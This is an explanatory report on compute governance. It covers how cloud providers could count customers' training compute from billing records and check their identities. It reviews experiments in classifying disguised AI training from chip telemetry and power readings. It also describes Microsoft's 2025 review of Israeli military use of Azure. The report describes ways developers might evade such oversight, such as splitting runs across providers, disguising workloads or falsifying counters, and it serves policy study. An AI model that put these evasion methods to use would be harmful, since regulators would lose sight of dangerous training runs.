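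Some companies that rent out computing power have a stake in what their customers do. SpaceX and Google compete with Anthropic in AI, and detailed telemetry from Anthropic's training runs might reveal more to them than Anthropic wants. Amazon, by contrast, has a financial interest in Anthropic's success. By April 2026 it had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, so a rule requiring AWS to report suspicious use by its largest AI customer would conflict with that interest.

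## Proposals to count each customer's compute from billing records

A provider that bills by the hour already has most of the figures it needs to estimate how much computing a customer has done. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require providers to use those figures to keep a running total of each customer's compute, and to check the identity of anyone who approached a threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, then described what else a provider could do for regulators. In 2026 two export-control researchers turned the count into an audit procedure.

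### Identity checks for the largest customers

Egan and Heim borrowed their checks from banking, but while banks check every customer, cloud providers would check only those at or above the threshold. They suggested starting the threshold at the compute used to train models like GPT-4. They expected this to cover a handful of models, all from firms that could afford the paperwork, since GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train.

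Such a customer would give the provider its proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. For each beneficial owner, the provider would record a full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number. (US rules count anyone who has substantial control of a company, or owns at least 25 percent of it, as a beneficial owner.) The provider would check these details against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing was for, and find out whether the customer was letting anyone else use it. It would not look at the customer's code or data.

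The provider would also report to the government any customer who fitted a "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim's examples include a company on the Entity List (organisations that face US export restrictions), a company that cannot explain where its money comes from, and a company that asks for far more compute than today's leading models needed.

A customer's total grows as it uses more compute, so the provider cannot always tell in advance who will reach the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and cutting off anyone who reaches it without having passed the checks. In a 90-day run that uses compute at a steady rate and reaches the threshold on the last day, the warnings would come on days 45 and 72. On a site like Amazon's Indiana campus, which could do 10^26 operations in about five days at a quarter of its top speed, they would come after two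 and a half days and four days. That is too little time to investigate a company's owners, so the provider has to check its biggest customers before signing a contract with them.

Egan and Heim thought nobody could get thousands of chips without talking to the provider's sales staff. Two months later, they wrote in a comment to BIS, *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), that negotiation usually began at about 512 chips. AWS now lets one organisation book up to 2,048 H100s through Capacity Blocks. That is far too few to finish a 10^26 FLOP run quickly, but it would matter if the threshold were lowered.

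Experience in banking also suggests that reporting rules need enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports and customers' efforts to avoid them both rose sharply.

### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud providers. As securers they would protect customers' models from theft, as record keepers they would store information about use, as verifiers they would check customers' claims, and as enforcers they would restrict customers who broke the rules. The roles need different data, and most leave the customer's work private.

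| Role | Data the provider needs | What stays private | Feasible in 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Who may enter the building or log in | Code, data and the model | Against ordinary thieves, but not against a well-funded state |
| Record keeper | Customer details, machine types, hours, power and network readings | Code and data | Yes, providers already do it |
| Verifier of identity | Company papers, owners' details, government registries | Everything the customer runs | Probably, if the checks are rigorous |
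| Verifier of the amount of compute | Machine types, numbers and hours, plus chip readings for a better estimate | Code and data | Yes |
| Verifier of the kind of job | Chip, network and power readings | Code and data | Probably, for the largest jobs |
| Verifier of details, such as which data a developer used | Code or data | Nothing, without special hardware | No |
| Enforcer | The account to restrict | Code and data, unless the rule is about one particular model | Yes for a whole account, no for a single model |

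The special hardware already partly exists. Chips such as the H100 have a protected mode in which the provider cannot see the job and the chip signs a statement about it. In principle, a customer could use this to prove, for example, that it had not used a certain dataset, while showing the provider nothing else. When Heim and colleagues wrote, several organisations were developing software for this, but nobody had fully tested it in commercial use.

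Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most records to themselves and report a customer to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Instead of closing an account, a provider could halt one job, reduce the number of chips the customer can use or fine the customer. A government could also tell providers to withhold machines for a very large run until the developer showed that it had notified the authorities.

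### From chip-hours to FLOP

A chip-hour is one chip rented for one hour. Converting chip-hours into FLOP requires the chip's top speed and its utilisation, which is the share of that speed it actually reaches:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second x utilisation x seconds x number of chips

Suppose a developer wants to do 10^26 FLOP on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100 on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, each chip does 4 x 10^14 operations a second, so the run takes 2.5 x 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. Finishing in 90 days would require about 32,000 chips. Heim and Egan made the same assumptions for a 60-day run and calculated that it would require 48,000 chips and cost at least $350 million at $5 per chip-hour.

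A provider's billing records show the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours billed to each customer. They do not show utilisation, so a provider that takes no readings from the chips has to guess it, and the compute count depends heavily on that guess.

| Actual utilisation | FLOP from 69 million chip-hours | Chips needed for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0 x 10^25 | 64,000 |
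| 30% | 7.5 x 10^25 | 43,000 |
| 40% | 1.0 x 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 60% | 1.5 x 10^26 | 21,000 |
| 100% | 2.5 x 10^26 | 13,000 |

A standard guess of 40 percent would miss some efficient developers. A customer who rented 50 million chip-hours would have a calculated total of 7.2 x 10^25, under the threshold. If its engineers reached 60 percent, its actual total would be 1.08 x 10^26, over the threshold. The most skilled developers are the most likely to be undercounted, and they are also the ones a regulator most wants to find. Assuming 100 percent avoids this but flags some customers who did only a fifth or two fifths of the threshold. That seems the better mistake for a first filter, because a flagged customer can correct it by showing its real readings.

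Even an exact count of the operations a customer's chips performed would not give the size of one training run. Egan and Heim estimate that developers use two to four times as much compute over a whole project as in the final run, because they test and refine along the way. A customer whose total came to 10^26 FLOP might therefore have trained a model with 2.5 x 10^25, which is above the European threshold but well below California's. To save memory, chips also repeat some operations during training instead of storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that a developer declares at 10^25 FLOP although its chips performed 1.5 x 10^25. The developer and the provider could therefore honestly report different numbers for the same run.

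Measuring utilisation is possible but not simple. Counters inside a chip record how many instructions it has run, though the provider may need the chipmaker's software to read them. Power draw is easier to measure but is not proportional to speed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that nobody has a simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation from sensors outside it.

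Published estimates can also be wrong. Heim and colleagues wrote that a run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation. The formula gives about 38,000 chips; 60,000 would fit a run of roughly 60 days.

Heim and colleagues also want providers to record the speed of a customer's cluster. A developer could stay below a threshold on total compute by training a model partly at one provider and continuing at another, but each provider would still see a cluster fast enough for a very large run. This works only if the speed threshold is low enough. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak above 10^20 operations a second. The 32,000 chips in the example have a peak of about a third of that, so they would fall below the threshold.

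### An audit of what providers supply

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) contains the most detailed procedure. Avellar and Grunewald looked for checks that BIS could introduce within about a year, and preferred ones that private firms could carry out, because BIS has little money and old technology. As of July 2026, the export rules did not directly cover access to chips through the cloud, so their "compute provisioning audits" were meant for a possible future BIS rule. Such a rule could, for instance, let a foreign cloud company buy American chips only if it sold no more than a certain number of FLOP to customers outside the United States.

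The audit has four steps:

1. The provider collects its records of which machines it gave to each customer, its bills and, where it has them, readings of utilisation or power.
2. It calculates each customer's FLOP with the formula. Where it has no measurement of utilisation, it uses a default figure or works from power draw.
3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares the result with the chip-hours it billed.
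4. Twice a year it sends the totals and the supporting records to BIS or to an accredited auditor.

Avellar and Grunewald call the method novel because nobody yet uses it, for export controls or anything else. They rate its effectiveness as medium, meaning that it gives real assurance but a sophisticated customer could get around it. They call it relatively invasive because it depends on information from inside the provider's systems. These ratings are their judgement and do not come from tests. For comparison, they give a high rating to visiting a data centre and counting the chips, and a low one to checking whether a customer's stated purpose fits its line of business.

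The provider carries out every step of this audit itself. Comparing the totals with its bills would catch arithmetic errors, but not a favoured customer deliberately left out of both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a stronger method that starts from the chips. An inspector adds up the uses that the provider has declared and proved, subtracts them from the total computation the chips could have done, and determines whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden run. BIS has some of the data it would need for this, since licence applications and export filings list how many chips each buyer received.

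With reports only twice a year, a 90-day run could also start and finish between two of them. The audit could then support a penalty, but it would come too late to stop the run. Warnings at 50 and 80 percent would give the provider a chance to stop it.

### What one provider cannot see

A developer who needed 10^26 FLOP and split the work equally among three providers would use a third of the threshold at each, too little to set off even the first warning. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud companies to share information as banks do. Under section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, American banks can tell each other about suspicious customers, which lets them spot patterns no single bank could see.

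Cloud companies are competitors, however, and US antitrust law limits what competitors may tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim take some hope from a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that well-designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. In 2015, Congress exempted such sharing from antitrust law. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes a similar exemption for AI developers, and cloud providers could ask for one too. Alternatively, providers could share the information only with the government and not with each other, as Heim and Egan suggest for reporting sales of compute by region.

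A technique called private set intersection would reduce how much the companies reveal. The software tells two companies which entries appear on both of their lists and nothing else, according to *Federated Analytics* (2023). Heim and Egan would use it on customers close to the threshold, so that a provider would learn only whether such a customer was also renting a lot of compute elsewhere. The software would miss a developer who signed up as two companies unless both providers had recorded the same beneficial owner, so sharing depends on the quality of the identity checks.

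Heim and colleagues argue that a well-placed threshold makes it hard to split a training run across providers to avoid detection. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each. A developer who wanted only twice the threshold would need just three. Researchers have begun to test whether a provider could recognise its share of a split or disguised run from telemetry.

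### Thresholds that age

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a 90-day run needs 32,000 chips today, at the slow rate a developer could match the result with about 11,000 chips after one year and 3,600 after two. At the fast rate, it would take about 540 chips after one year and nine after two. Even the slow rate would make a fixed threshold obsolete within a few years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

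Egan and Heim expected the compute threshold to become outdated and wanted the government to review it regularly with industry. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that researchers give new models a broad set of tests, and that regulators lower the threshold when a model matches the previous best score with less compute. The European Commission can already change the threshold in the AI Act without a full vote of Parliament.

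But each cut to the threshold brings in more customers. At Heim and Egan's price, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $350 million, one of 10^25 about $35 million, and one of 10^24 about $3.5 million. Many companies and universities can afford $3.5 million, and checking them all would no longer be the light burden that Egan and Heim promised. *The Closing Window* concludes that counting compute would probably stop working if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

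Heim and colleagues expect new abilities, and new risks, to appear first in the models that use the most compute. If they are right, counting each customer's compute will point to the developers who reach those abilities first, for as long as the largest runs need huge numbers of chips. It will be much worse at finding people who reach the same abilities two years later on a small cluster, which is a serious gap if the ability is dangerous in anyone's hands.

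### Ability gained after training

Developers can also improve a finished model, or get more out of it by running it for longer. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, point to Qwen3-4B, a small open model that performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers had it combine many attempts at an answer. Fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further on new data) typically takes less than one percent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, that is fewer than 700,000 chip-hours, or about 320 chips running for 90 days.

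Defenders of training thresholds can reply that a weak model stays weak however long it runs. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the most impressive demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They answer that more people can reach a dangerous level of capability as cheap models improve, even if the best models remain ahead. Ansari would keep the thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve attention, and regulate what happens after training in some other way.

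A provider could apply the same formula to inference, since chip-hours are counted the same way for any job. But the total would be a poor guide to danger, because a large one mostly shows that a service is popular. A company that answers harmless questions for millions of people may use thousands of times more compute than one person who runs a model all weekend to find a way into a hospital's network. Goemans and colleagues doubt that this kind of misuse would stand out to a cloud provider.

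### What customers would give up

Supporters argue that these schemes protect privacy because the provider needs no new information about what the customer runs, and because the threshold is so high that few customers are affected. Heim and colleagues add that those few are companies, and that privacy laws such as the European Union's mainly protect individuals.

Providers can count compute from the chip-hours already on each bill, but checking the companies that buy it still involves personal data. Egan and Heim's list includes the home addresses, birth dates and nationalities of beneficial owners, and someone who owns a quarter of a start-up has the same privacy rights as anyone else. Goemans and colleagues cite criticism from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that know-your-customer checks for cloud providers conflict with privacy rules. A high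 threshold limits the harm to privacy but does not remove the conflict. Checking every foreign customer, as the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024, would make the conflict far larger.

Foreign customers also have reason to worry about what a government might do with the records. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. They suggest that American providers could report customers in allied countries to those customers' own governments, which would then pass some of the information to Washington. A French company might well prefer this, but it would require an agreement between France and the United States, and the European Court of Justice has already struck down two arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

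### Developers who own their chips

A developer that owns its data centre would be reporting on itself, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such a developer and its in-house provider have a strong incentive to collude. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, direct inspections, and licences that a company could lose if it broke the rules. Bank regulators face a similar problem with companies that run their own banks.

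*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how such a developer might cheat. The developer could declare that 80 percent of its chips were serving users and 20 percent were training models, when the whole site was working on a single run. An outside cloud provider might notice this from the connections between machines, but could still miss a developer that ran one large job in stages and described them as separate projects.

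A more ambitious proposal is to count computation at the chips themselves. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure processor beside each AI chip that records how much computation went into every intermediate result. The processor would attach this record to the result as a receipt and pass both to the next chip. Anyone with the finished model could trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and add up the computation they record. The total would be the FLOP used to produce that model, which billing records cannot show, and the method would work whether the developer owned or rented the chips. However, it would require new hardware for every relevant chip, and the chips that developers already own would keep running without it.

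## Experiments in detecting AI training from usage data

A compute count does not show what a customer's chips were doing. To find out without reading the customer's code, a provider has to classify workloads from usage data. This works well when customers don't disguise their work. Classifiers trained on recordings from MIT's Supercloud computers recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, across ten kinds of model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers on customers who do disguise their work, but several researchers have since done so.

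### What training looks like from outside

Training and inference both begin with a forward pass, in which the model turns its input into a prediction. Only training continues with a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's parameters should change, and an optimizer update, which changes them. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) estimate in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the backward pass takes twice as much energy as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running a model on it.

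The most consistent sign of a large training run is sustained load. Its chips work hard for weeks, while the load on a chatbot's chips varies with its users' requests. The chips in a training run each process a share of the data, then all stop at regular intervals to combine their results. Computing draws more power than communicating, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls about once a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). Inference lacks this regular cycle because requests continually join and leave the queue.

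Memory traffic is a third sign of training. During the optimizer update, the chip mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, and its power draw dips briefly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this step makes training stand out more than anything else.

However, some other work looks similar to training. A chatbot processing a long prompt does dense arithmetic, much as a model in training does. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 configurations of non-training work, and 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range of training. A classifier therefore has to use changes in the readings over time rather than a single snapshot of a chip.

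### Nine counters, read once a second

Rahman and Tajdari's study, published in June 2026, used only the counters built into Nvidia chips. Once a second, their software recorded how busy the processor and memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and the amount of data passing in and out of the chip. Reading these counters does not noticeably slow a customer's job, and none of them contains the customer's code or data.

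They made 1,404 recordings on nine kinds of chip, from a laptop's to the B200, a recent data centre model:

| Kind of work | Recordings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 867, of which 421 disguised | Image classifiers, language models with up to 70 billion parameters |
| Inference | 352 | Chatbots, speech recognition, image generation |
| Other | 185 | Scientific simulation, crypto-mining, video rendering, idle chips |

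The researchers cut each recording into 30-second windows and calculated 166 figures for each window, such as the average power draw, how much it varied and whether it repeated at regular intervals. They then trained a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each classify a window through a series of yes-or-no questions, and took the trees' most common answer. To test it, they divided the recordings into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been used for testing. All the windows from one recording stayed in the same group, so the classifier was never tested on a recording used to train it.

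The classifier labelled 98.2 percent of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others as training. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. A classifier trained on eight kinds of chip was at least 99.4 percent accurate on undisguised work on the ninth, so a provider would probably not need to train a new one each time it bought a new generation of Nvidia chips.

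These tests were fairly easy, because the classifier had usually seen other recordings of the same job. When Rahman and Tajdari held out every recording of a job from training, accuracy on undisguised work was still high, averaging 97.6 percent.

### When users disguised the work

Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both evader and detector for five rounds. In each round they devised new ways to make training look like something else, measured how many evaded the classifier, and retrained it on them. By the end they had 20 families of disguises.

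| What the classifier had learned from | Disguised training it detected |
|---|---|
| Honest work only | 0 to 100 percent, depending on the disguise |
| This disguise, among others | 100 percent |
| Other disguises but not this one | 95.2 percent on average, 59 percent at worst |
| Other disguises, against a user who had studied an earlier version of the classifier | 43 percent and 87 percent for the two families |

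The classifier was very good at catching evasion methods it had been trained on but unreliable against some new ones. Before the last retraining, users who had studied it evaded detection up to 94 percent of the time. A provider that relied on such a classifier would have to keep it secret and test it continually, as companies do with spam filters.

Training on several chips was much harder to hide. The classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of it when disguised, even when it had not seen the disguise before, because the chips still had to exchange data. This matters more for compute thresholds than the 43 percent result, since nobody can reach 10^26 FLOP on one chip in a reasonable time. But Rahman and Tajdari tested only four multi-chip disguises, all from the round before users could study the classifier, and no machine had more than eight chips.

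The experiments also assumed that nobody had tampered with the counters. That is reasonable when a provider monitors a customer and controls the software that takes the readings. But a company that owns its data centre also controls that software, so it could send a regulator false readings.

### Measuring a machine nobody trusts

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues looked for readings that would remain reliable despite this problem. They give the chip a puzzle and time the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with something else.

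Three of the puzzles used by Monfared and colleagues keep the chip calculating. One is a search that many parts of the chip can work on at once, one is a chain of steps that must run in order, and one is the multiplication of huge tables of numbers, which is also most of the work in a modern AI model. When the researchers ran language models on the same chip, the puzzle answers came later, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

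The fourth puzzle tests the chip's memory. The inspector fills 60 gigabytes of it with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs all the data. If the owner has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a large model, the chip must fetch it back over a slower link. On an H100 this delayed the answer by more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to measure even over a network.

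The tests by Monfared and colleagues show whether a chip is busy, but not what it is doing. The researchers ran them while models were answering questions, not during training, and did not measure how often the tests would raise a false alarm or miss a busy chip. The three computational puzzles also use extra power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test barely does either, but it occupies three quarters of the memory on a standard 80-gigabyte H100, and few customers would pay for a chip with so little memory left.

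The method adds little for a cloud company, which has simpler ways to see that its own chips are busy. It would be more useful to an inspector checking whether a company's supposedly idle chips really are idle, including at developers that own their data centres.

### Sensors on the power supply

An inspector could clamp a sensor around the chip's power cable. The operator cannot fake this reading with software and can alter it only by changing what the chip does. Gargiulo and Kulp tested this method on an H200, recording 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier told training, inference and everything else apart with 97 percent accuracy on models it had not seen.

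They then tried four ways to disguise training, which cut its speed by 28 to 69 percent. They tested a classifier on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent under the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule to look for the dip in power during the optimizer update raised detection under the fourth to at least 98 percent.

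In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the work an operator had declared and flagged anything different, rather than teaching a detector to recognise training. During continuous monitoring, the detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary inference, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

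Kimpson's detector, which flags undeclared work, would suit a treaty under which a data centre promises to run only certain programs. It is poorly suited to a public cloud, because infrastructure-as-a-service customers can run whatever they like and few could give the provider a complete list in advance. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared. The detector was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip ran undeclared work unrelated to AI.

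### Traces of a split run

Each of these methods covers one machine or one group of machines, so none can detect structuring, or splitting up a training run, by itself. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that a split run still leaves enough traces to find. They present two algorithms but did not test either on real data.

Seferis and Fist argue that a customer who adds fake activity to disguise a training job must still do the arithmetic that training needs. Providers would therefore look at each job's total computation, its speed in operations per second and the data flowing between its machines. A job over the limit on all three would count as training, and a job over only one or two would count as possible training. They suggest a limit of about 10^24 operations per job, a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold, so that providers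 could still detect the parts of a training run split across several jobs.

The second algorithm combines jobs that may be parts of one training run. For each customer, it adds up the computation used by possible training jobs that ran one after another, and by those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the total exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough for a very large run, the algorithm refers the customer to an inspector.

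Their conclusion depends on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs.
2. Those providers can record computation, speed and data traffic without reading the customer's work.
3. They know who their customers are.
4. They share information about large jobs with each other or with a central body.
5. A developer wants its model within about 18 months, because a later one would be out of date.

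The third and fourth look weakest. The algorithm adds up jobs by customer, so someone who signs up under two names gets two totals. Data traffic might link the two accounts, but only if someone could compare the records of both. No central body collects such records today, and the largest AI developers use chips in several countries.

The fifth assumption lets Seferis and Fist set a speed limit, so that a customer who stayed under it would need at least three years to train a leading model. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the limit is about 10^18 operations a second, the top speed of roughly 1,060 chips like the H100 on 16-bit numbers. Any customer with more chips than that would be referred to an inspector, including a company that used them only to answer questions. AWS lets one organisation book almost twice that many chips without negotiating a contract.

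Seferis and Fist would rather inspect an innocent customer than miss a dangerous run, and they expect the burden to be small because few companies can afford such large clusters. That expectation was more plausible when orders of a thousand chips were unusual.

Seferis and Fist identify one kind of training on which their method fails, where the parts hardly need to exchange data. Researchers had cut the traffic between sites about 500-fold, but only for small models on a few dozen chips, and Seferis and Fist think that even a thousandfold cut would leave detectable traffic when training the largest models. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* takes the threat more seriously, because recent methods could let a developer train a leading model without one big data centre.

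### How many innocent customers a classifier would flag

The effect of a 3 percent false-alarm rate depends on how many customers the provider checks. Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 customers who say they use their chips for something other than training, and ten of them are lying. The provider judges each customer once, with the 98.9 percent detection rate and 3.06 percent false-alarm rate from Rahman and Tajdari's study. It would catch nearly all of the ten liars but also flag 306 of the 9,990 honest customers, so only about one flag in 32 would be right.

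The table compares this with a case where the error rate is lower, and with one where the company first uses its bills to pick out the 100 customers who rented enough chips for a large run. The table assumes that all ten liars are among those 100.

| Customers checked | False-alarm rate | Honest customers flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.06% | 306 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 50% |
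| 100 | 3.06% | 3 | 78% |
| 100 | 0.1% | Fewer than 1 | 99% |

In this example, checking fewer customers helps more than using the better classifier, and it costs nothing because the company already has the billing records. Counting compute before running the classifier also means that small customers aren't checked.

The company would judge each customer repeatedly. A day has 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so at a false positive rate of 3.06 percent, a single chip doing innocent work would set off about 88 false alarms a day. If the errors were random, the company could flag only customers whose windows mostly looked like training over a day, and it would almost never flag an honest one. But this would not help honest customers if the errors came from a few kinds of job that always look like training, and they ran those jobs.

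Kimpson ran two published classifiers from Gargiulo and Kulp on his own recordings. The one trained to resist disguises misclassified every window of ordinary prompt processing as training. The other misclassified only 2.4 percent of those windows but completely missed one of the hidden training runs.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham offer a better way to combine many readings. Their detector looks for the once-a-second beat in a whole data centre's power use. It has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent for each five-minute window, which would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. They therefore added up the evidence across windows and raised an alarm only when the total was very unlikely to be chance. This method wrongly flagged 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent days, and caught 87 percent of training runs within a day against the best disguise they found.

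Even when a classifier correctly flags a job as AI training, the flag may not matter, because training is legal and many customers train small models or adapt existing ones. The classifier cannot tell a company adapting a model to its own documents from one hiding part of a very large run, so the provider would still need to know the size of the job and have some idea of who the customer was.

### From a test bench to a live cloud

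The recordings in the June study lasted less than three minutes on average, while a large training run lasts months and breaks down, restarts and changes. Even a stable job can look different from one day to the next. When Kimpson recorded a model generating text for a few minutes and used only that recording as a reference, his method flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. Recording over several days mostly solved the problem for one model on one chip, but a cloud company has thousands of customers who keep updating their software.

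Rahman and Tajdari did not test chatbots that serve many users at once, large data-processing jobs or business forecasting, all of which are common on a real cloud. They also tested only Nvidia chips. Google's own chips and Amazon's Trainium, which Anthropic uses in very large numbers, have different counters. AWS would need a classifier that works on Trainium to cover Anthropic, its largest AI customer.

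Nobody has published a test of these detectors on a cluster of thousands of chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated their data centre because measurements from real ones are proprietary. The detectors rely on a regular swing in power draw, which was only about 0.4 percent on one chip. The swing should be stronger across a large cluster, but other things can imitate or hide it. A chip's own power controls can cause a slow, regular swing, and large batches of inference may produce a similar one. Power swings also cause trouble for the electricity grid, so some operators may install batteries or other equipment to smooth them out, and a meter on the grid side would then no longer pick up the signal.

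Hiding a training run also seems to be expensive. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham trained a real language model under their best disguise, it needed 93 percent more compute to become as good as one trained normally. That would add about $325 million to a $350 million run. But the model had only 30 million parameters, and the extra cost at full scale could be proportionally larger or smaller.

Cloud companies could answer many of these questions themselves. They have years of usage data from real customers, and they know from their largest contracts which customers were training models at the time.

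## Microsoft and the Israeli military in 2025: a provider acting on its records

In September 2025 Microsoft switched off some of the cloud services it sold to Israel's Ministry of Defense, after searching its own records for signs of misuse. Heim and colleagues had proposed that providers play a similar enforcement role in AI oversight. The dispute was about stored phone calls rather than a training run, and Microsoft was enforcing its terms of service rather than a law. But an AI rule would require a provider to follow the same steps, from the first allegation to the cut-off.

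### The calls on Azure

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, in a joint investigation with the Israeli outlets Local Call and +972 Magazine, reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the reporters interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian obtained leaked Microsoft documents.

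The unit, Unit 8200, does roughly the same work as the US National Security Agency. Its own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. In late 2021 its commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and engineers from both sides then built a separate area within Azure for the unit. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour". Three intelligence sources told the reporters the unit had used the archive to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the archive had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

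By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, which the reporters said was equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The number of hours depends on file size, and this conversion assumes about 58 megabytes an hour. The reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of army units bought services from Microsoft. A storage bill shows how much data is stored and where, but identifying the contents takes someone who knows the project.

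Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity, that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting, and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians through its services. After publication, the Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever helped it store or process data.

### Two reviews of the same customer

Microsoft had already investigated this customer once. In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted messages. Azure groups a customer's services into subscriptions, which Microsoft can bill and manage separately. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reported that internal Microsoft data linked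 several of these subscriptions to Unit 8200.

For the first review, Microsoft's staff interviewed dozens of employees and read documents, and an outside firm did further fact-finding. In a statement on 15 May, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken its terms. It also said it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did in its government cloud, which other companies supply. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* that Microsoft did not name the outside firm, publish its findings or say whether anyone had consulted the Israeli military.

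The second review began on 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's report. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling, which had technical help from a consulting firm. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote to employees about what the investigators had looked at. He said that Microsoft does not open customers' content in this type of investigation and had not done so in this one.

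| Evidence | What it could show | Did the second review use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Azure storage consumption, by country | How much data the ministry kept in the Netherlands | Yes |
| Use of AI services | Which services the ministry used, and how much | Yes |
| Financial statements and internal documents | What Microsoft had sold and planned | Yes |
| Microsoft's emails and messages | What its staff knew and discussed | Yes |
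| The ministry's stored files | Whether they were recordings of calls | No |
| People outside Microsoft who knew the project | What the files were for | Only through the Guardian's reporting |

Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the evidence supported "elements of The Guardian's reporting". The evidence included the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands, which is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that Microsoft stored its data. Smith did not say outright that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms, although AP reported it that way. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources outside the company "had information we could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments".

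Microsoft has not explained why its second review found what the first had missed. The storage figures must have been in its billing systems in May, since it charges for storage. A likely reason the first review missed them is that it addressed a broad question, whether Azure had helped to harm people, which billing data can hardly answer. For the second review, The Guardian's reporting gave Microsoft a military unit, a type of file and a country to check.

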